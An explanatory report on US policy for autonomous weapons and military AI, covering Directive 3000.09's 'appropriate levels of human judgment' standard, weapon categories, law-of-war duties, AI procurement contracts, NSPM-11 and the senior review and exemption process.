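# Human judgement standards for autonomous weapons and AI safety review in defence contracts

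## What are autonomous weapons, and how do armed forces buy AI?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades, mostly for narrow jobs such as destroying radars or intercepting missiles. Progress in artificial intelligence has widened the range of things a weapon can recognise and attack. It has also brought commercial AI models into military use, where they sift intelligence and help staff officers to plan. Governments say that people must still exercise judgement over lethal force. That requirement now has to be applied both in the policies that govern weapons and in the contracts through which armed forces buy software.

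Much of the vocabulary is American. The US Department of Defense has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, and scholars and diplomats elsewhere argue over the policy's definitions. Since September 2025 the department has also used "Department of War" as a secondary title under an executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). "The Pentagon" is shorthand for the department under either name.

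### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09 or "the directive", classifies weapons by who selects the target and gives little weight to how sophisticated the machinery is. Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. It can still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to the target. The Congressional Research Service gives "fire and forget" missiles as an example. A person picks the target, and the missile then reaches it without further guidance. The Switchblade 600 is also semi-autonomous. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it dives on a target and destroys itself in the attack.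 Early versions could pursue a selected target even after losing the radio link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), but a human operator flew the drone for most of its flight.

The operator of an autonomous weapon gives up control before anyone has chosen a particular target. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, detects enemy radar emitters and attacks them by itself. According to Just Security, this arguably makes it autonomous under the American definition.

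Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. They select and engage targets by themselves, but their design lets an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US Navy ships carry to defend against incoming missiles. In its automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires at them unaided while the crew watches and can stop it.

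People often describe the same distinctions by the human's place in a decision "loop". A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop, a supervised one has a human on the loop, and a weapon that runs without supervision leaves the human out of the loop. In practice, a weapon with a human in the loop attacks only if the operator approves, while one with a human on the loop attacks unless the operator intervenes.

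Under the directive, the specific target group an operator selects can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a general class of target, or a particular model of tank, is too broad. In a harder case described by Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm searches for them one by one, it is unclear whether the operator's original selection still covers what it hits.

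An observer cannot always classify a weapon by inspecting it. The American company Anduril sells the Altius drones, which can recognise targets, track them and coordinate attacks as a swarm. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target. Just Security therefore concludes that forces reportedly use a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. A change of orders or settings could move such a drone from one category to another. The classification of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya is also disputed. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described attacks without a data link between operator and drone, and some analysts concluded from this that the drone had acted autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, rejects that reading and says a human operator carries out the drone's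 strikes.

Whether a current weapon counts as autonomous depends on the definition used. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. However, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest with the V2U. In it, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande use a more demanding test, in which a machine must take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find the target and choose how to strike. A drone could fail that test and still be an autonomous weapon under the directive.

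The American definition is broad. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) treat it as the exemplar of a "standard view" shared by the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, and note that it covers radar-hunting missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines. (The Pentagon's directive excludes mines separately.) Britain's Ministry of Defence once used a much narrower definition, limited to systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could therefore say that it had no such weapons and no plans for any. A government's assurance that it does not field autonomous weapons therefore means little unless we know which definition it is using.

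### Software that advises, and software for everything

A decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets or actions, but does not itself fire, so a person has to decide to shoot. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that armed forces have used such systems since the 1970s. Early versions relied on decision trees that experts wrote by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from large volumes of data. Palantir's MetaConstellation, one of the newer systems, combines feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic sensors, ships' identification signals and social media. Vision models pick out vehicles and buildings in the images, and analysts can ask the system questions in plain English.

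The directive does not cover such software because it is not a weapon. Bondar and Mande think this leaves out the software where lethal decisions are increasingly made. They argue that software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and directs drones could soon select and engage targets as the directive uses those terms, so the definition should cover any software agent able to do so, whether or not it is inside a munition. They are concerned about systems that develop from programmes like Maven Smart System, targeting software that the Pentagon made a formal programme of record in March 2026. But it is hard to know how far to widen the definition. Lundgren and Wood observe that the existing wording, read literally, already covers a chatbot that picks out foreign social media users and posts messages at them. For now, targeting software counts as an adviser rather than a weapon because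 a person approves the target, and how meaningful that distinction is depends on how carefully the person checks it.

A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, fits these categories badly. Engineers design a missile for a known task, and the armed force can test it against that task before storing it. But a language model has no single task. The same model can draft a supply report in the morning and summarise intelligence on a possible target in the afternoon, and it may be one component of a larger decision-support system.

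Armed forces also buy AI differently from weapons such as missiles. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies in its audit *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Most of the contracts were for services, in which the vendor supplies AI capabilities and outputs throughout the contract. Officials running some of the most sophisticated systems told the auditors that the quality of that service affected results more than the quality of the algorithm did. Such a supplier keeps some control over its product after delivery, which a missile maker usually does not. It can update the model and, unless the contract prevents it, may be able to restrict or withdraw access.

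### What the law of war asks

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, imposes three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack. The treaty that states them most fully is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). The United States never ratified the Protocol but accepts the three duties as binding on its forces.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. It also prohibits weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Engineers can measure how often a sensor mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle, but it is much harder to measure how well a machine recognises a soldier who is trying to surrender.

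Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. There is no fixed formula for weighing the two. For example, the military value of destroying a bridge depends on what the enemy was about to do with it, and a commander may have that information but a munition does not.

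Under the rules on precautions in attack, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. They must also call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is hard to meet with a weapon that searches on its own for an hour after launch, because the people responsible may no longer be able to see what its sensors detect. A state's own legal review of each new weapon is supposed to catch designs that cannot meet these rules.

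### How the Pentagon buys AI

Most American defence purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general rulebook for procurement, which offers several kinds of contract. A fixed-price contract suits a product that officials can specify in advance, such as a software licence. When they cannot yet say exactly what they need, they can use a cost-reimbursement contract, under which the government pays the supplier's allowable expenses. Officials can also place orders under contracts that an agency has already negotiated, which is faster but leaves less room for new terms. Staff at the civilian disaster agency FEMA told the GAO that after ordering this way, they could not require their AI vendor to do testing after the award.

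The alternative is an "other transaction" agreement, which generally falls outside the regulation. Congress lets the Pentagon use these agreements for research, prototypes and follow-on production. The two sides can negotiate intellectual property and accounting terms more freely, which attracts technology firms that do not normally work for the government. In July 2025 the department signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, including Anthropic, each worth up to $200 million. The GAO has found that this flexibility carries a risk of less accountability and transparency than an ordinary contract. Less transparency would make it harder to find out what limits a supplier and the Pentagon have agreed on the use of a model.

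### Who can change which rule

A military AI system sits under several layers of rules, and different people hold the pen for each.

| Layer | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Additional Protocol I | The member states, by agreement; each state decides for itself whether to join |
| Statute | The annual defence authorisation act | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto |
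| Presidential memorandum | NSPM-11, on AI in national security | The president alone |
| Department directive | Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon's leadership, within the limits set by Congress and the president |
| Contract | The July 2025 agreements | The government and the supplier together |
| Usage policy | A supplier's rules for customers of its AI model | The supplier alone |

The human judgement standard is in the fourth row. Ashton Carter issued the directive in 2012 as Deputy Secretary of Defense, and Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the 2023 edition. Neither needed a vote in Congress. Legislators have so far mostly asked for information. By law, the Secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and must report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A provision in the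 act for fiscal year 2026 also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the directive's review requirements. Some senators wanted to go further in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a committee bill that would regulate autonomous weapons by statute, and a less detailed House version that left more to the Pentagon's discretion.

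Presidents can move faster. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced an earlier national security memorandum, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and required a review every year after that.

The same memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also move to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote in its introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that most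 people see the order to end contracts as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic.

A usage policy has the weakest legal footing of the six. The supplier can rewrite it at will, but it binds a government customer only to the extent that the contract incorporates it. Its practical force comes from the supplier's control over the model, since a company that runs the model on its own servers may be able to refuse requests that the written terms allow.

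## What does the American human judgement standard require?

The American standard is one sentence in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), supported by several paragraphs of duties. The directive took effect on 25 January 2023, and a Congressional Research Service (2026) primer dated March gave January 2023 as its latest update. The wording may soon change, because NSPM-11, which the president signed on 5 June 2026, set a deadline of 3 September for an updated directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, and the 2023 version remains the standard until it does.

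### One sentence, word by word

The design of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon's obligations depend on nearly every word of this requirement.

The duty concerns how weapons are designed. The military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies, which develop and buy them, must deliver weapons with which people can exercise judgement. This does not guarantee that a tired or hurried crew will judge well, and the directive deals with the crew's conduct separately.

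Either a commander or an operator can exercise the judgement. The operator controls the weapon or its platform, while the commander may be far away and never see the target. Before development starts, senior officials must check that the design allows for human judgement in the "envisioned planning and employment processes" for the weapon, so decisions made during planning count. For example, a commander who sends a radar-hunting drone against an air-defence site chooses the area, the hour and the type of radar to attack, and considers whether the drone could hit a nearby civilian airport's radar by mistake. Those choices can satisfy the standard even though nobody approves the attack on each individual radar.

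Judgement is also different from control. A pilot who steers a drone controls it, while a commander who launches a weapon knowing how it will behave has exercised judgement but may have no further control over it. The rival standard of meaningful human control places more emphasis on the link between a person and what the weapon does after launch.

The directive's glossary defines 17 terms but not "appropriate". American diplomats have explained at the United Nations that the omission is intentional. According to Just Security, the US mission described the standard in a 2016 statement as deliberately vague because the right level of judgement changes with the environment in which a weapon operates. In an August 2018 white paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States rejected any fixed level for all circumstances, explaining that the appropriate level can differ between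 weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. In a guided missile, for example, a machine can do all the steering while a person alone decides what to hit.

Finally, the judgement is about the use of force, which is broader than a single shot. The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force, including both physical attacks and non-kinetic ones such as jamming. Requiring a person to approve every engagement would rule out all autonomous weapons, which by definition select and engage targets without further intervention. The judgement can therefore come earlier, when someone decides to deploy or activate the weapon.

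A commander acts on what is known at launch, but by the time the weapon arrives, the enemy trucks may have left and a bus may have taken their place. The directive limits this risk by requiring weapons to complete an engagement within a timeframe and geographic area that fit the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The directive sets no maximum time or area. The gap between decision and impact may be seconds for a gun that intercepts missiles close to a ship, but it could be an hour for a drone that searches for targets. The longer the gap, the more the standard depends on how well the commander predicted what the weapon would encounter.

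### Why "a human in the loop" is a misreading

The directive does not require a person to approve a target before a weapon attacks it, although many people take the standard to mean that there must be a "human in the loop" in this sense. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 directive does not use it either.

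The directive's structure also rules out that reading, because two of its provisions would make no sense if a person had to approve each target. One exempts from senior review some weapons that fire without a person's approval, provided that an operator supervises them and they defend against sudden or massed attacks. The other provides a route to approval for autonomous weapons that fall outside the exemptions. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

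The Pentagon has added to the confusion. In June 2026 a defence official told the news site NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that, according to the directive, forces using autonomous capabilities have always had a human operator "in the loop". The official may have meant only that a person is always responsible for using the weapon, since the statement went on to place responsibility on the operator and the chain of command. But the claim is wrong in the usual technical sense of the term. The crew of a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, for example, is only on the loop.

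Fielding a weapon that chose its own targets with nobody watching would not necessarily break the directive, which matters for anyone who relies on the official's assurance. The Pentagon would need to show that the design allowed an appropriate level of human judgement, and it would normally need senior approval.

Some department leaders have made the opposite mistake and, Lawfare reports, treated the 2012 directive as a de facto bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems. Just Security also takes a restrictive view, saying the natural reading of the current text is that the armed forces do not currently authorise the deployment of offensive, fully autonomous weapons. It has found no reports to the contrary, but notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly. The text supports only the narrower conclusion that such weapons need approval, and does not show whether anyone has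 given it.

### What operators, trainers and designers must do

Anyone who authorises, directs or carries out the use of these weapons must act with appropriate care. They must follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders on when and against whom it may fire. A commander can therefore misuse a weapon even if its design meets the standard.

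When people exercise judgement before launch, that judgement depends heavily on their training. For example, a commander who does not know that a sensor sometimes mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles cannot make a sound decision about sending the weapon over farmland. The military services must certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities, the doctrine for using it and the relevant tactics. They must also review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to interfere.

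The Department of Defense also sets requirements for the human-machine interface, meaning the screens, controls and alerts a crew uses to monitor and operate the weapon. Trained operators must be able to understand it readily, including which actions they perform and which the system performs. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

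The directive requires that "relevant personnel" be able to inspect and explain the technologies and data sources behind the weapon, but it does not specify who these people are. They could be engineers at a test centre rather than the weapon's operators, so the rule does not ensure that an operator can find out why the weapon has marked a particular vehicle as hostile.

Under the directive, commanders in the field must use a weapon as it was designed, tested and approved. They need specific approval to modify an exempt weapon, or use it in a new way, if that would take it outside the exemption. For example, a change of settings or orders might turn a drone such as Anduril's Altius from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, and a local commander cannot make that change alone.

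For weapons that use AI, the directive also applies the Pentagon's AI ethical principles, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. One of them requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring an off switch for every AI weapon. The principle does not specify how quickly the switch must work, or whether it must work when an enemy jams the radio link.

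### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to:

- cyberspace capabilities, whether autonomous or semi-autonomous
- unarmed platforms, whether or not a crew is on board
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Some of these exclusions have little effect on the human judgement standard, because an unguided shell selects nothing and a person steers a wire-guided missile. Others are more significant. A cyber tool that spread through a network and chose which computers to disable would fall outside the directive, however little human judgement went into each choice. A surveillance drone is also outside it, even if it finds the targets that other weapons attack.

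The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic notes that it does not apply to the CIA, and that the United States has no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons or on their use in law enforcement and border control.

The exclusion of systems that are not weapons is probably the most important one for military AI as forces now use it. The same target-recognition software can fall under different rules depending on where it runs. If it runs in a drone that shows possible targets to an operator, who then picks one, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive expressly covers weapons that point out potential targets in this way, so its duties on design, training and the interface all apply. If the software runs in a command centre and produces a list of targets for staff officers, it is a decision-support system and not itself a weapon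 system, so none of those duties applies.

The officers might then send the chosen targets to a semi-autonomous missile. The directive would apply to the missile and require an operator to select its target, but it would not regulate the quality of the advice behind that selection. It has no rule on how many proposals an officer may approve in an hour, what evidence the software must display, or how well the officer must know the software's error rate.

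Forces already use such software on a large scale. NOTUS writes that Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran in 2026. That averages one attack every 86 seconds, although many staff officers would have shared the work. The use of AI drew scrutiny after American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. The report does not establish that software chose the school, but a person approving a strike will catch outdated data only if they have the time and information to check it.

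Software that only gives advice is still subject to other rules. Officers who rely on it remain bound by the law of war, and the AI ethical principles require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" when using AI. But those principles are short and general, and they lack the directive's detailed requirements for interfaces and operator training.

### From the 2012 text to the 2023 text

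The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and made only administrative changes to it in 2017. According to Lawfare, the department revised the directive because its ten-year term ended in 2022. Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the original, called the revision the first major policy update since 2012 (Scharre, 2023, *NOTEWORTHY*). Horowitz called it "not a major policy change" and said its aim was clearer language. The two descriptions are compatible because the department rewrote much of the document but left the central sentence almost untouched.

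| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Design must allow "appropriate levels" | Same requirement |
| Limits on an engagement | A timeframe that fits human intentions | A timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| Result of testing and training | Measures "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | Measures will provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
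| Loss of communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not begin choosing its own targets | No separate rule, but a weapon with an intended autonomous mode does not count as purely semi-autonomous |
| Specific target group | No definition | A definition that excludes general classes and types of target |
| AI | No mention | Ethical principles and added testing requirements |
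| Systems that are not weapons | No express exclusion | Express exclusion |

Some of these changes tightened the standard. The geographic limit matters for a weapon that can travel far while it searches. The definition of a specific target group prevents an operator from selecting every tank of a certain model and still calling the weapon semi-autonomous.

Other changes loosened the language. The newer phrase, "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works, is a weaker promise than to "ensure" that it does. The 2023 glossary also defines minimising failures as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not as seeking the lowest possible risk by never attacking. The newer wording is more realistic, since no test can prove that a weapon will never fail, but it leaves officials to decide how much risk is acceptable.

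Under the Department of Defense's 2012 text, a semi-autonomous drone that lost its radio link could continue only against targets that an authorised person had already selected. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, used the kind of weapon the drafters had in mind. According to Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal. The 2023 text classifies a weapon by its intended modes. If designers give a drone a fallback mode in which it searches for new targets when an enemy jams it, the drone has an autonomous mode and cannot use the simpler approval route for semi-autonomous weapons.

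The definition of target selection also changed slightly, from the "determination" that a target is to be engaged in 2012 to the "identification" of a target for engagement in 2023. Software that lists possible targets arguably identifies them for engagement, even though it does not determine that anyone will attack them. Read literally, the newer definition therefore brings such software closer to selecting targets, although the new exclusion keeps it outside the directive. Nothing suggests that the drafters intended this effect, and the department presented the revision as a clarification.

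The 2023 text also replaced "human operator" with "operator" in its definitions. The glossary still defines an operator as a person, so a machine does not count as one.

### Is "appropriate" too vague?

Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard's clinic reviewed the new text together and judged it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. One of their objections is that the directive does not define "appropriate".

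Because the directive sets no level of human judgement, the department that wants a weapon also decides how much is appropriate for it. Two groups of officials could examine the same drone, reach opposite conclusions and both claim to have followed the directive. An outsider who thought a weapon allowed too little human judgement would have no stated level to compare it with.

Defenders of the standard reply that any fixed level of human judgement would suit few weapons, an argument the 2018 white paper makes in general terms. Requiring a person to approve every shot would defeat the purpose of a ship's missile-defence gun, which may have only seconds to stop several missiles at once. Requiring only that a person switch the system on would suit that gun but be far too weak for a drone searching a city for people to attack. Replacing the American phrase with "meaningful human control" would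 not remove the difficulty, because that term is equally ambiguous, according to Just Security.

The reply is a convincing argument against requiring one level of human judgement for all weapons, but a less convincing defence of having no published criteria. Just Security lists several factors that affect the right level, including the weapon's function, the time available, the operating environment and the ways the weapon might fail. The Pentagon could use factors like these to set different expectations for different classes of weapon. It could also require each programme to state which decisions people will make, what they will know when they make them, and how long those decisions remain valid.

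The directive already contains part of such a scheme. Its limits on time and area, interface rules and training duties are specific enough for officials to check. Its exemptions also suggest what the drafters regarded as safe enough. Defensive weapons that use lethal force without a person's approval are exempt from senior review only if an operator supervises them and their targets are "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. But these provisions do not set a minimum level of judgement for every autonomous weapon.

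### The 2026 argument over definitions

NSPM-11 does not specify which parts of the directive the Pentagon must change. The White House wants the new text to ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI deliberately and that its AI systems leave commanders' authority intact. The update must also be consistent with the memorandum's general policy of eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and requiring AI to be reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The order to revise the directive does not mention human judgement, so the Pentagon could keep, strengthen or weaken the existing sentence on human judgement and still claim to have followed the president's instructions.

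Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that he feared the Pentagon would move too fast, and wrote to the Defense Secretary asking what the revision would consider. Horowitz was less worried about the revision because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months, which supports the annual review that the memorandum requires. That review also gives the Pentagon's leaders a regular opportunity to relax the standard.

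Outside experts have focused on definitions. A Just Security article argues for tightening the existing ones rather than replacing them, and says the Pentagon should explain how closely bounded a specific target group must be. In its example, a drone swarm is sent against a tank formation, which then scatters. The uncertainty affects both classification and accountability. If the swarm hunted down individual vehicles and violated the law of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target could be held responsible.

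Just Security also asks where "agentic warfare" fits in the existing definitions. The AI company Scale AI uses the term for systems that not only sort information but also plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. Such a system might combine incoming intelligence, offer a commander several courses of action, and then carry out parts of the chosen one. The definitions classify a weapon by who selects its targets, which works poorly when a network of software and weapons shares that task.

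Bondar and Mande at CSIS want the definition to cover targeting software. NSPM-11 supports their view by placing accountability at every level of command and treating AI as a stack of technologies that extends well beyond individual weapons. But they offer two versions of how much the directive should cover. Their formal definition would include software that directs an attack by itself, but it would not count today's targeting software as autonomous as long as a person approves each target. Elsewhere they suggest that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. That could include a program that only recommends targets, and perhaps one that plans fuel deliveries for a strike. The Pentagon would have to choose between these versions before it could apply the idea.

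A better definition of an autonomous weapon would not settle how much thought a person must give to a machine's proposal. The Senate's version of the annual defence act addresses that problem more directly. NOTUS reported in June that it would forbid the armed forces from using AI to plan attacks without incorporating "appropriate levels of human judgment". This would make the directive's phrase law and extend it to planning software, which the directive leaves out. The bill does not specify what that judgement would involve, so the objection to "appropriate" would apply to it too.

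## Who must approve an autonomous weapon in the United States?

The 2023 text of the directive does not fix how much human judgement is appropriate, so officials have to decide that for each weapon. For most new autonomous weapons, four senior Pentagon officials share the decision, giving three approvals before formal development and three before fielding. Some weapons skip this senior review because they are only semi-autonomous or do one of a few narrow jobs. Every weapon that the directive covers still needs testing and a legal review.

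### What the tests must show

Under the Department of Defense directive, the service or agency that develops a weapon must test it, whichever purchasing route it uses. Engineers run developmental tests while they are still refining the design. Later, operational tests show how the weapon performs under realistic conditions.

A weapon must function as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". An adaptive adversary changes its behaviour in response to the weapon. If a drone recognises tanks by their outline, for example, enemy crews may cover their tanks with branches, build wooden decoys or jam the drone's radio. Finding 95 of 100 uncovered tanks on an empty test range would not meet the criterion, because nobody there tried to fool the drone.

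Testers also have to check the limits on time and area. A weapon that cannot meet them may get more input from its operator, but without a radio link it can only stop. The response to a lost link is therefore one of the most important things to test in any drone that searches for targets.

Other tests deal with software. Testers must look for behaviour that nobody designed (emergent behaviour), which might appear when many drones react to one another. They must check that the weapon can withstand cyberattacks. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data. Otherwise, a drone that mistook a new type of lorry for a missile launcher might keep doing so for months.

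Any change to an autonomous weapon after it enters service requires tests to confirm that its critical safety features still work. Engineers can describe a weapon by its operating states, such as searching, tracking and attacking, and by the transitions between them. If an update allowed a drone to start searching after it lost its link, that would be a new transition, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could order a new operational test of the whole system. The Congressional Research Service notes that machine learning can also change how a system operates and so require new tests.

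The directive does not set a maximum error rate or any other numerical threshold. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and the evidence must be in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement could cause. A drone that hunts warships in the open sea could therefore pass with weaker evidence than one that flies over a town. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

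Outside scrutiny of the tests varies by programme. The research under secretary oversees and evaluates developmental testing, but the chief operational tester evaluates only the weapons under that office's oversight, which include the largest programmes. If a cheap drone falls outside that group, the service that wants it may also be the main judge of its operational tests. The chief tester's office may also soon have less capacity, because the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

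### Six approvals from four officials

The directive requires three officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking officer in the armed forces. Before fielding, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment. At either stage, any one of the three officials can hold up the weapon by withholding approval.

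The first review examines a design and a set of plans. By the second, the developers should have evidence.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design has the features that commanders and operators need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its interface and the training allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within human intentions, or stops or asks | No separate check |
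| Risk to people and objects that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon take account of it | No separate check |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in use, data or surroundings |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct faults quickly |
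| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate and the interface is easy to understand |
| AI ethical principles | Plans are in place to follow them | Use of the AI will be consistent with them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The officials check the limits on time and area, and the risk to bystanders, only at the first review, when much of the evidence does not yet exist. The test results at the second review should be relevant to both, but the directive does not require the officials to check either again.

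A service can do research and build early prototypes without senior approval, because the first review is not due until formal development is about to begin. In the largest programmes, formal development begins at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to full engineering work. In other programmes, it begins after engineers have reviewed the preliminary design. The second review comes before fielding, which covers any operational use, including the use of a prototype, but not tests, exercises or experiments.

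The text is less clear about finished products. It requires both reviews for a weapon that the Pentagon will develop and then field. This suggests that a drone bought complete from a company would need only the review before fielding. In that case, senior officials would first examine the design when it was already hard to change.

An approval covers the weapon that the officials reviewed and modest variations on it. A modified version needs two new approvals if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to put it outside the original approval. This rule is hard to apply to software that engineers update every few weeks. A full senior review of every update would be impractical, yet a year of small updates could produce a very different weapon. The directive does not specify how to assess their combined effect.

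An Autonomous Weapon System Working Group supports the senior officials. Its members represent those officials, the Pentagon's lawyers, its chief AI officer, the chief operational tester and several parts of the Joint Staff. All must be federal employees or serving military personnel. If a service asks, the group advises whether a weapon needs senior review and what problems might arise during that review. It has no vote. Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the group's job was to "put the paper package together" and that senior reviewers were "ultimately making the call".

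The new Autonomous Warfare Command could change who submits weapons for review. At present, the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies do so. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November 2026 that calls for talks with Congress by the end of the year on giving the command acquisition powers and other powers like those of a military service. If the command gets them, it may develop and submit its own weapons. The published plans do not replace the officials who approve weapons.

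### Which weapons are exempt

Four groups of weapons do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that protect staffed bases or crewed platforms from sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and that select only equipment as targets
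- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

Some exemptions from senior review are stricter than others. A weapon that guards a crewed ship must be responding to a sudden or massed attack, but one that guards an uncrewed vessel does not have to be. A jammer does not need an operator supervising it. But any weapon that selects people as targets without an operator choosing them needs senior review, even if it only defends a base and an operator is watching.

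Exempt weapons still go through the ordinary acquisition process. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that Pentagon guidance requires officials to document each exemption before formal development and again before fielding. However, the directive does not require a service to consult the working group before deciding that a weapon is exempt. The service that wants the weapon can therefore be the first to judge whether it needs senior review, and a broad reading of "semi-autonomous" could let the weapon avoid that review altogether.

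### How one drone could fall into several categories

Suppose the Army wants a drone that can circle for 40 minutes, recognise armoured vehicles with its camera and dive on one with an explosive warhead. The Army expects the enemy to jam the drone's radio link. The approval the drone needs depends on what the Army designs it to do. The last two rows of the table show versions of the same drone for other jobs.

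| Design | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator picks a vehicle on a screen. If the link fails, the drone attacks that vehicle or gives up. | Semi-autonomous | No |
| An operator picks a particular tank formation before launch, and the drone finds and attacks it. | Semi-autonomous, if tactics make it likely that the drone will see only that formation | No |
| An operator picks a vehicle. If the link fails, the drone can search for other tanks. | Autonomous, because it has an autonomous mode | Yes |
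| The drone picks tanks while an operator watches and can stop it. | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, because it is not defending anything |
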